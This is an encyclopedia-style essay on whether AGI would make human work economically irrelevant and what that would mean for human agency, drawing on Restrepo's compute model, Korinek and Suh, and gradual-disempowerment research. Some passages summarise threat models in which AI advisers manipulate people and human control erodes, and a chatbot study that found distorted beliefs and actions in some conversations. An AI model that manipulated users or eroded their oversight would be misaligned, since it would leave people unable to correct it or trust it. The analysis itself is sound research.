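# Human economic irrelevance after AGI and its effect on human agency

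## What it means for people to be needed

Human economic irrelevance is when an economy no longer depends on people's work because machines can do nearly all of it. Economists have studied the prospect mainly as a problem of wages and income. Researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence also treat it as a problem of power, because employers and governments might lose the reasons that dependence gives them to look after people. How serious that would be depends partly on what it means to be needed and what people lose when they no longer are.

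Imagine a town with one large factory. The factory hires the townspeople, the treasury taxes their wages, and the army recruits from the secondary school. Then the factory's owner installs AI systems and robots that do every job, including the manager's. The treasury now collects more from the company's profits than it did from wages, and the army switches to autonomous vehicles and shuts its recruiting office. The townspeople still vote and own their houses, and they may be richer than before if the government sends out generous cheques. But the company and the government used to benefit from the town's school, hospital and road because they needed its workers, taxpayers and recruits. Now the townspeople depend on law and goodwill alone to keep those services.

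### AGI, compute, capital and the labour share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do all or nearly all the economically valuable work that people do, though some definitions are stricter than others. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what AGI would do to ordinary people's bargaining power, quote OpenAI's definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" allows for some people to remain indispensable. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI more strictly, as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work at some finite cost, so no one would be indispensable. Even then, using a machine for a particular job might cost too much to be worthwhile.

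Compute, the computing resources on which AI systems run, is limited. Using an estimate for early 2023, Restrepo puts the total capacity of the economy's computers at about 10^21 operations per second. He puts the capacity of a single human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so by these figures the computers together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He expects total computing capacity to keep growing, with no obvious ceiling in the near or medium term.

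Drago and Laine use "capital" to mean the things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that can pay for them. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for human work. In the United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If AI did the work, most of that income would go to the owners of capital unless governments redirected it.

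### Economic relevance and instrumental relevance

A person's economic relevance is the degree to which their work adds something that others will pay for and would miss. An owner's nephew who draws a salary for doing nothing doesn't meet both conditions, and neither does a woman whose disabled brother depends on her unpaid care.

Instrumental relevance means being needed by others (firms, states, armies, political movements, perhaps one day AI systems) for their own ends. Economic relevance is one form of it, but other forms hardly affect pay. Conscripts earn very little even when a general cannot hold the front without them, because the state can compel them to serve. Candidates spend months trying to please voters in swing districts, though the law forbids them to buy votes.

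Drago and Laine make nearly the same distinction when they ask why powerful actors, such as states, corporations and other large organisations, care about ordinary people. One reason is that people offer a return on investment, through taxes or profits. The other is that people affect whether those actors keep their power, through votes or credible threats. Both give people leverage, the power that comes from being able to withhold something others need. Strikes and refusals to pay tax are familiar examples. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, adds that people can also not be around to do the work.

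Armies need conscripts for what they can do, so a machine that does it better ends that need. Replacing conscripts also ends their ability to refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues regard soldiers' and police officers' freedom to refuse as one of the things that tie governments to the governed. Voters, by contrast, are needed because of the rule that only citizens' ballots count, and no advance in technology makes them redundant while that rule holds. People could therefore lose all economic relevance and still keep some instrumental relevance. The argument about disempowerment is largely about whether the rule would survive once voters had little else to withhold.

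Being needed is different from being valued for one's own sake. A grandmother with advanced dementia is of no use to any firm or political party, but her family would still grieve for her. Being needed also doesn't guarantee decent treatment, since armies need conscripts and get them killed. AGI does not directly change how much people matter to those who love them, but this kind of care tends to be limited to people we know. Drago and Laine allow for it when they ask why anyone, in a world of superior machine poets and philosophers, would care what a human being does, "unless that human is someone they personally know". The official who decides on a town's hospital budget does not know the townspeople. States do spend heavily on people who will never repay them, including the very old and the severely disabled. This may be because institutions value people for their own sake, or because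 working voters support the spending in the expectation that they will grow old themselves. In a world without workers, we would expect the spending to continue under the first explanation but not the second.

### Replaceable, undercut, unmissed

Irrelevance comes in degrees, and it is easy to slide from a mild one to a severe one without noticing.

A worker is *replaceable* when someone or something else can do the job. Most workers already are. For example, a bus company that loses a driver hires another. AGI in Restrepo's sense makes everybody replaceable by a machine.

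A worker is *undercut* when the replacement also costs less. A replaceable worker is not necessarily undercut, because compute spent on one task is unavailable for another. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, but takes so much compute that running it is impractical, so the human therapist keeps her practice. In his model, a person's wage can't exceed the price of the compute that would do their work, but people can go on working at or below that limit. Economists disagree about how high the limit would be.

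A worker is *unmissed* when nobody would notice if the work stopped. Restrepo ends his paper by writing that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in "the AGI world, we would not be missed." In the long run of his model, total output is the sum of what compute and people contribute. If every group of workers halved its effort, output would fall by half of labour's share of output. If that share were 1 per cent, output would fall by 0.5 per cent, and the share keeps falling toward zero as compute grows. Restrepo's result assumes that compute grows without bound, and it has no date attached.

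Someone can be unmissed without ever being undercut, so the two need not happen in order. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing (producing energy, moving goods), from supplementary work, which it need not expand (hospitality, arts and crafts, perhaps academic economics). People may keep doing some supplementary work permanently because compute has better uses. They would have jobs, customers and wages, but growth wouldn't depend on them. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

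It also matters that his thought experiment is about half of everyone rather than one person. One cashier can quit tomorrow without noticeably affecting national output, and the same is already true of most individuals. If all the cashiers quit, though, the shops close. AGI mostly threatens this collective importance, which gives a strike its force.

### How the idea developed

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz set out much of the economic side early, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), a working paper that became a book chapter in 2018. They modelled what they called worker-replacing technological change, in which a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. They saw distribution as the main challenge and thought that taxes and transfers could in principle leave everyone better off. In their last pages, they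 warned that if people failed to assert ownership over highly intelligent machines, people and machines would compete for land and energy, and people would lose unless somebody took counteracting steps. They also borrowed the historian Yuval Harari's labels, "the gods" and "the useless", for a society split between technologically enhanced people and the rest. They set the politics aside in a footnote, as an important and maybe even more difficult question.

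Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a different account of the politics in *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes human reasoning becoming uncompetitive and hardly mentions jobs. AI systems trained by trial and error become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and human intentions about the future matter less and less by comparison. Investors still own their shares, for instance, but advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has an effect. People get richer for a while, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The scenario assumes that researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend.

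Rudolf Laine joined the two lines of thought in an essay on capital after AGI, which he later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*. He claimed that most people's power over the world comes from being able to do useful work. When owners of capital can buy that work from machines, they can do more than ever, and everyone else loses their main source of power, even if a basic income keeps them comfortable. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the claim from the economy to culture and the state. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of deliberate controls such as voting and partly because they cannot run without people. In April, Drago and Laine named the result the intelligence curse, comparing it to the trouble of rentier states, which live on oil or minerals instead of taxing their people's work.

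By then, Christiano's condition was no longer part of the argument. As Mowshowitz points out, the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require AI to disobey, revolt or conspire. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what the people it acts for want, would not by itself prevent it. He also warns that "gradual" means slower than a sudden takeover and could mean only a few years.

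The newest disagreement is about whether people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop making matters worse. This criticism seems fair, and it bears on whether people would still be needed, because a movement against automation needs members. People with nothing left to offer an employer might still need one another.

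### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks although they may be prosperous, as in the town with the generous cheques. Kulveit and colleagues' cultural comparison is with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and connections with one another have in some ways never been livelier, while their cultures stay marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. People could lose most of their share of influence and still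 always be able to meet their basic needs.

### Cause, constituent or resemblance

Agency is the ability to form one's own aims and influence what happens in line with them, alone or with others. Losing economic relevance might affect it in three ways.

Economic irrelevance might cause people to lose agency. A government that no longer needs its citizens might stop listening to them, until their votes change nothing. Kulveit and colleagues argue for a link of this kind. If the link is causal, a constitution or a shareholding could block it, at least in principle, as long as it remains in force after people are no longer needed.

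No longer being needed might itself be a loss of agency, if doing work that others depend on is part of having a say in the world, and in that case no constitution would help. Or it might only resemble a loss of agency. A man who retires on a full pension can feel on the first Monday that nothing he does matters, even though he still has his savings, his vote and his free time. He has lost a role, and with it some of his sense of agency, the feeling that his actions make a difference.

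Published definitions differ on how disempowerment relates to agency. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines gradual disempowerment as a "permanent loss of human agency", so by that definition disempowered people cannot keep their agency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI systems in practice, treats disempowerment as more than diminished agency, because someone can act effectively on values that are not authentically their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that people can depend on AI without being disempowered, and that they can have meaningful agency without supervising every action.

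People can have agency without being economically relevant. An heiress who has never worked may control a large company through her shares, and thousands of people act on her decisions even though nobody would miss her labour. She is still instrumentally relevant, because the company's managers need her consent. More generally, people have reason to take into account anyone who can affect what they care about. A person whom nobody needed for anything, not even for a signature or for staying out of the way, could hardly have influence over much beyond their own private life. Complete instrumental irrelevance would therefore be strong evidence that a person had already lost agency over shared affairs. Economic irrelevance is not evidence of that loss, but it is an open question whether people could become economically irrelevant and still be needed in other ways.

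## What human agency consists of

Take a woman who rents a flat. She feels at home there and has painted the kitchen yellow. She could afford to move to any of two or three other flats in town. Her landlord needs her rent to pay his mortgage, so he fixes the boiler when she complains. She and the town's other tenants vote for the council that writes the housing rules, which forbid the landlord to evict her without good reason.

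People use the word "agency" for several things that bear on how much control a tenant has over her housing. She has a sense of agency if she feels at home, personal autonomy if she could move, leverage if her landlord needs her rent, a part in collective steering if she votes on the rules with others, and security against arbitrary power if her landlord can't evict her at will.

If the landlord inherits a fortune and stops caring whether anyone pays him rent, the tenant loses her leverage, and the boiler may stay broken for longer. Her savings, her vote and the eviction rules are unchanged at that point. Kulveit and colleagues ask roughly whether the equivalents for whole societies would stay unchanged, and that question is hard to discuss without keeping these five things separate.

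### Feeling in control

People's sense of agency is often wrong. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) recounts a sociologist's observation from the 1960s that cab drivers in St. Louis threw dice hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Most buttons at New York's pedestrian crossings do nothing because the lights run on timers, but people still press them.

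People can also feel less control than they have. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, review evidence that people's sense of agency tends to drop when an AI system seems to have more agency of its own, even if their actual control hasn't changed. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a related experiment in which 300 people each read one of three accounts of a legal decision. Their average sense of control, on a seven-point scale, was 5.07 when AI played a small part in the decision, 3.94 when it played a moderate part and 3.32 when it played a large part. But the accounts also differed in how much authority they gave the human, so the lower scores may simply reflect an accurate reading of the accounts.

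Regular use of AI seems to increase people's sense of agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most often, participants reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. One business owner's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, then let her down ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that chatbots had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80. Fewer people felt better able to deal with institutions, and an actor in Germany spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The sample excludes people who tried chatbots and gave up, and four of the nine authors work at Google, which has its own chatbot. The researchers warn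 that the feeling may not translate into lasting or material gain.

Someone has lost their sense of agency when they no longer feel that what they do matters. That is a real loss, but it is weak evidence of how much influence they have.

### Options and the ability to choose among them

Personal autonomy means having real options and being able to choose among them. A cleaner who can't afford the fare to Portugal has no real option of spending the winter there, even though nobody forbids it. An addicted gambler has the option of staying at home, but he can't act on his wish to quit. People lose autonomy when they have fewer real options, or when something other than their own judgement determines what they choose.

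AGI could make the economy very rich and give people far more to choose from, while persuasive machines get better at making those choices for them. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) tries to account for this in welfare economics. The usual theory takes people's preferences as given and treats people as better off when they get more of what they prefer. In Perrier's model, their welfare also depends on their rights over their own choices and on the institutions around them, including safeguards against manipulation. Satisfying a desire that someone else planted doesn't count the same as satisfying one's own, so a population could get everything it asked for and still be worse off than it appeared.

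### Leverage and collective steering

People lose leverage when they can no longer withhold what others need from them, or when others stop needing it. A law against strikes takes leverage away from nurses even though hospitals still need them. AGI could make nurses unnecessary, and a strike would then put no pressure on hospitals.

Of the five components of agency, only leverage requires by definition that others need something from you, so people would have no leverage if nobody needed anything from them. Whether they would also lose their options, votes and legal protection is disputed.

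Collective steering is people's ability to set the direction of their society together, by changing laws, replacing governments or deciding how to use a technology. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) defines user agency to include one form of it, a community's capacity to shape how companies develop and deploy AI. One voter among fifty million has almost no steering power alone, but the voters together may have a great deal, which they would lose if elections stopped changing what governments do.

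Elections could continue even if people lost their steering power, so a more exact standard helps. Many political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) favour contestatory democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, this means citizens don't have to will every law, but they must have an effective opportunity to challenge their representatives' decisions. Officials have to give reasons in public, and everyone needs equal access to an impartial body that hears objections. By this standard, people who could file unlimited objections would still have lost their steering power if those objections had no effect.

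### Living without a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit told the online magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being free meant not having a "boss". In his theory of freedom as non-domination, which builds on this idea, a person is free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". In this view, such a capacity makes a person less free even if nobody uses it.

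The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this absurd, because he has only become better at living with a master. In his earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit says that free people can look everyone else in the eye and don't have to keep watch on the whims of the powerful.

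Some critics reply that this is a roundabout way of talking about risk. They object to having a kind master only because he might turn nasty, and would have no objection if he certainly never would. Pettit answers that improving the master's character or reducing his power can each make interference unlikely, but only reducing his power makes the slave freer. The critics have a point about perfect certainty, but nobody has that kind of certainty about a master, or about the owners of a country's AI systems and their heirs.

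It is less clear what makes power arbitrary. Some republicans say power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Others, including Pettit, say the people subject to it must control it themselves. Imagine a state that pays every citizen a generous allowance under published rules, never departs from them, and lets nobody vote. Its citizens are secure on the first view but dominated on the second. The first view is more useful for distinguishing the five senses of agency, because it allows people to have security without steering. On either view, someone loses their security as soon as another person gains uncontrolled power over them, even if nothing else in their life changes.

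### Six cases

An enslaved worker is the clearest example of someone who is needed but has almost no agency. His owner may be ruined if the work stops, but the worker has little leverage because he can't quit and the owner punishes refusal. A hired labourer doing the same job is needed just as much, and the law gives him more agency.

A well-kept cat has food, warmth and affection, but it has no say in how it lives, and its owner can give it away tomorrow. A sheepdog works for its living and its owner has just as much power over it, so being useless isn't what makes the cat powerless.

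When someone retires, she immediately loses her economic relevance, but she can still draw on her savings and her vote still counts. An heir who controls a company has more leverage than most people who work, even if he has never had a job.

A young child has few options and no vote, and parents decide nearly everything. Some critics cite this case against Pettit because parents have much arbitrary power over children, yet family life is still good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a relationship can be good overall and still improve when one side has less arbitrary power, as happened when Western law gave children rights. Children didn't have to be useful to benefit from those rights. But they are also future workers and taxpayers, so a state's care for them doesn't reliably show how it would treat people with no economic future.

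People who live on a state allowance can differ in how much they depend on an official's goodwill, even if they receive the same amount and do equally little work. In one country, parliament fixes the sum by law, everybody receives it, and a court hears complaints. In another, an official reviews each claimant every month and can stop the money without giving a reason. Republican political theorists worry about dependence on state aid because claimants may have to stay on good terms with an official. Some of them favour an unconditional basic income, though others disagree. Whether dependence is wrong even on the best terms is a separate, moral question.

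The five people could each feel powerful or helpless, whatever their real position. The other four senses of agency come out like this:

| Case | Needed for work? | Personal autonomy | Leverage | Collective steering | Security against arbitrary power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved worker | Yes, highly | Almost none | Slight, because refusal brings punishment | None | None |
| Pensioner with savings and a vote | No | High | Some, through money and vote | A voter's share | High while the law holds |
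| Heir to a company | No | Very high | High, through ownership | More than a voter's share | High while the law holds |
| Young child | No | Low but growing | Almost none | None | Partial, through children's rights |
| Well-kept pet | No | Very low | None | None | Very little |
| Citizen on a state allowance | No | Depends on the sum | Mainly the vote | A voter's share | Depends on who can stop the money |

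Economic relevance is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for agency. If AGI takes away people's agency by making their work unnecessary, it has to do so by changing something else, such as the law, the terms of the allowance or the effect of a vote. The link is causal, so its strength could vary between countries.

Pensioners and heirs keep their agency even though they are economically irrelevant, but they live among people who work. Taxes on wages help pay for the courts that protect their savings, and human police officers enforce the rulings. Their cases therefore don't show that everybody could be economically irrelevant at once and keep their agency.

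### When handing over a decision gives up control

If AI systems do most of the work, they will make most of the decisions that go with it. Not all of those decisions should count as a loss of agency, because people often hand over decisions without losing control. A man who hires an accountant to do his taxes tells her what he wants, can read the return before she files it, and can hire someone else next year. She extends his control, because she helps him achieve something he couldn't have managed alone.

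People can even give someone else the power to refuse them. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob overrules her on a bad evening, he does so on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement by waiting a day. If Bob instead changed the lock and decided for himself when she was fit to drink, Andrea would no longer be in charge, even though she might not notice any difference that evening.

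One could try to judge delegation by its results. Perrier defines a delegate's divergence as D = U − W, where U is the objective that the delegate pursues and W is the welfare of the person it acts for. This is useful for chains of delegation. Say a pensioner asks an AI assistant to look after her savings, the assistant hires a second agent to choose funds, and that agent hires a third to trade. If their objectives are U₁, U₂ and U₃, the last agent's divergence from her welfare is the sum of the steps:

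(U₁ − W) + (U₂ − U₁) + (U₃ − U₂) = U₃ − W

If each agent leans slightly towards trades that earn fees, the small departures add up, and the pensioner may be badly served even though no single link looks bad. But departures in different directions can cancel out. As Perrier acknowledges, the subtraction only makes sense if objectives and welfare share a common scale. It's hard to see how anyone would establish one for a real pensioner.

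A deeper problem with judging control by results is that a person can be perfectly served without being in control. Divergence measures how well a delegate serves someone, so a master who always did exactly what was best for his slave would have a divergence of zero.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 failure-mode analysis by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, offers a better test. The Sienickis point out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority, and they see an existential danger only if people permanently lose those ways. For example, a town could put an AI system in charge of its water while the council keeps the power to change the objective (cheaper water or a cleaner river), the rules (never cut off a household) and the authority (who may switch the system off and run the pumps). As long as the council can change all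 three, the town still has control, even if no councillor understands the pumps.

The power to revise an arrangement has to be usable in practice. The Sienickis warn that formal authority could outlast effective influence. The council might keep its legal right to dismiss the system for decades after the last engineer who could replace it had retired. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) raises a similar problem for individual users. Having the final say over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the action the AI carries out. The study therefore examines whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over how the AI carries it out. To revise an arrangement, a town or a single user has to notice that something is wrong and have an alternative to switch to.

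It also matters whether a loss is permanent. The Sienickis separate how much agency people have at a given moment from the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. A town halfway through a twenty-year contract may have little influence over its water now but a good chance of regaining that influence. Another town might change the system's settings every week but risk losing its influence permanently because its last alternative supplier is going out of business.

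The test doesn't settle how influence is distributed among people, which is one serious gap that the paper acknowledges. If five shareholders could revise every objective and nobody else could revise any, humanity would arguably pass the test, even though most people would have lost control of their society.

### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

People already hand decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, is the first large study of what happens when they do. Two of the four, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

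They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her to rank economic needs above wildlife when that ranking doesn't reflect her own values. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she submits because she is short of time.

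Under this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS isn't disempowered, since losing the skill doesn't stop them from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. A prisoner can be fully empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts as he thinks right. The study therefore covers only part of one of the five senses of agency, the ability to choose for oneself. It leaves out how many options a person has, along with leverage, steering and security.

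The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely, such as technical help with code. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Transcripts seldom show what a person values or does next, so the grades mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. More than 95 per cent of the grades were within one step of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-point scale, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would miss it only on the severe cases.

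According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

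The researchers also found signs of actual harm involving beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and involving actions in 0.018 per cent. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. Some users sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives, then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Claude seldom pushed these people. They asked it what to do or write and mostly accepted the answer, so Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their agency. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but users who had taken on false beliefs stayed satisfied. The share of conversations with moderate or severe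 potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

All of this evidence comes from one company's product. The study doesn't link conversations over time, so we don't know whether the man who asked for a script in December was writing his own messages by March. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show how often a friend or a horoscope would have had the same effect.

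The rates are weak evidence about society-wide influence in either direction. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, people could think clearly and know their own values in a country where their votes changed nothing. The paper does suggest a connection. Before AI replaces workers outright, people who work with it will compete against people who don't. If the human-AI teams win and their output systematically departs from human values, more and more of the economy and culture will too. This is an argument rather than a finding, because the study didn't examine what such teams produce.

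The connection to people's power to revise an AI system is more direct. Citizens who learn about the system mainly from the system itself may not notice when they should change it. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and test what they can still judge and do without it.

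## How much human work would be worth after AGI

For most people, work is the main thing they can withhold from others, so their leverage after AGI would depend partly on how much their work was still worth. In most economic models, it would still be worth something. People could keep earning wages, perhaps good ones, even as wages as a whole fell to a tiny share of the economy.

### People and compute as substitutes

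Restrepo's model is the simplest way to see how both could happen. An economy needs many kinds of work, and either people or computers can do each of them. Say that L people do a certain kind of work, that Q units of compute go into it as well, and that it takes α units of compute to replace one person. The amount of work done is then

X = L + Q/α

If nobody knows how to automate a kind of work, its α is infinite and compute adds nothing. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is his definition of AGI, and that total compute grows without limit. He counts the energy and machinery needed for physical work as part of compute. Replacing someone can still take far more compute in one job than in another.

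He also assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles total output, and that markets are competitive, so employers pay exactly what each extra hour of work or unit of compute adds to output.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work by what happens as output grows without limit. For bottleneck work, either the amount of work or the value of an extra unit of it must also grow without limit, while for supplementary work both can stay bounded. He suggests that policing is a bottleneck and the work of courts is supplementary, though he notes that the boundary depends on what future people want.

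### An economy with two jobs

In a simple model economy, 100 workers either haul goods or plan where the goods should go. Output is the square root of the amount of hauling multiplied by the amount of planning. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling only one raises it by 41 per cent, so both are bottlenecks. Without AI, 50 workers do each job, output is √(50 × 50) = 50, and each worker earns 0.5.

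Once AGI arrives, replacing a worker takes four units of compute in haulage but only one in planning, so it seems sensible to leave haulage to people and planning to computers. With 400 units of compute this works well, because 100 units of haulage by people and 400 units of planning by computers give an output of 200.

If compute grew to 3,600 units and people still did all the haulage, the economy would have 36 times as much planning as haulage, and output would be 600. Moving some of the compute into haulage would raise output to 1,000. As compute grows, its owners lose more by keeping it out of haulage.

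Restrepo makes the same kind of argument more generally. If any bottleneck were left to a fixed number of people, it would fall further and further behind the rest of the economy, so computers eventually do at least some of the work in every bottleneck. People may still work alongside them, but only supplementary work can stay entirely human.

### How compute sets wages

Once computers do some of the haulage, each human hauler is worth exactly four units of compute, because that is how much she frees for other uses. The 100 workers are together worth 400 units, and we can simply add them to the machines. Output in the example is (Q + 400)/4. If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's general formula is

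Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Y is total output, Q is total compute, and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. H is the compute needed to replace everyone, counting each person in the job where they save the most compute. In this formula, the contributions of people and machines are simply added together, so more machines no longer make each worker more productive, as they do before AGI.

A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace them. In the example that is ¼ × 4 = 1, and it stays there however much compute the economy acquires:

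| Units of compute | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The workers have twice the pay they had before AI and almost none of the income. The rest goes to whoever owns the compute.

The limit also applies to people in supplementary work. If a waiter's wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace him, a restaurant would replace him. Restrepo concludes that people will keep doing this kind of work because many are available and their wages are low.

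Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If the ten workers in the example left to live without AI, they would produce 5 between them, and they now earn 10. If the AGI economy paid them less than 5, they would do better to leave. The proof covers workers as a group, so people in some occupations could still lose a great deal. Its baseline is also an economy in which computers do no work. Today's workers already earn more because of computers, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they would earn more than they do now.

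Wages could even grow if AI did scientific research. In Restrepo's model, better technology would then raise the output of every unit of compute, and his equations imply that wages would rise at the same rate as technology. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), wages would grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent, so workers would quickly get richer while their share of output fell towards zero.

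### A limit on labour's share

In these formulas, labour's share of income can be at most H/(Q + H), the human share of the economy's total compute. If each of 8 billion people counts as 10^16 operations per second, the low end of Restrepo's main range for the brain, then H is 8 × 10^25 operations per second.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Josh You (2026) put the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, the research group that published his essay, converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second, so the world total is roughly 4 × 10^22 per second.

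| Machine compute (operations per second) | Upper limit on labour's share |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10^22 (May 2026) | 99.95% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 10^27 | 7.4% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% |

The first row shows that the limit would hardly bind at the current stock of compute. It isn't an estimate of labour's share today, since the formula applies only after AGI and leaves out land and most other capital. The limit could tighten quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 10^27 in about nine years and 10^30 in fifteen to sixteen years.

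Today's chips probably couldn't supply 10^27 operations per second. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so reaching that speed with H100s would take about 350 terawatts, well over ten times the world's current rate of energy use. Chips would have to become much more efficient, or the growth would slow.

The limit depends just as much on the estimate of the brain's compute. At 10^18 operations per second per person, it would be 89 per cent when machines supply 10^27, and 0.8 per cent at 10^30. Counting people by their brains could also greatly overstate the compute needed to replace them, because an employer only needs enough to do the job. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that reasoning tasks take a language model 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second. If 10^13 were enough to replace anybody, H would be 8 × 10^22, only about twice the compute that already exists.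 So the calculation is good evidence that labour's share would become tiny if compute kept growing, but it is little help in predicting when that would happen.

### Fast and slow automation

The transition could be much rougher than the end state. Suppose engineers in the two-job economy learn to automate planning long before haulage. By the time there are 39,600 units of compute, human haulers are so scarce that each earns almost 10, and wages make up half of output. When engineers then automate haulage, output jumps from 1,990 to 10,000 and the wage drops from almost 10 to 1. That is still double the wage before AI, but it wouldn't help a hauler who took out a mortgage based on the higher wage.

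Restrepo finds drops of this kind when compute is plentiful and automation is limited by a lack of know-how. If firms have the know-how but compute is scarce, they automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though wages still fall for some groups in some years.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. In its model, work consists of small tasks that need different amounts of compute, and machines can do every task below a rising threshold. Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the economy more productive and people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, but it lowers wages when too many people compete for too few tasks. Building more machines helps workers as long as some necessary tasks still need a person, because labour is then scarce.

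If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, labour stops being scarce once machines can do more than K/(K + L) of all tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Soon afterwards wages fall by about 85 per cent, and labour is no longer scarce when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. Workers would have little warning, because automation would have been raising their pay until shortly before the fall.

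Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change over time. When machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain, wages rise indefinitely and output grows by about 2 per cent a year. When full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, while growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

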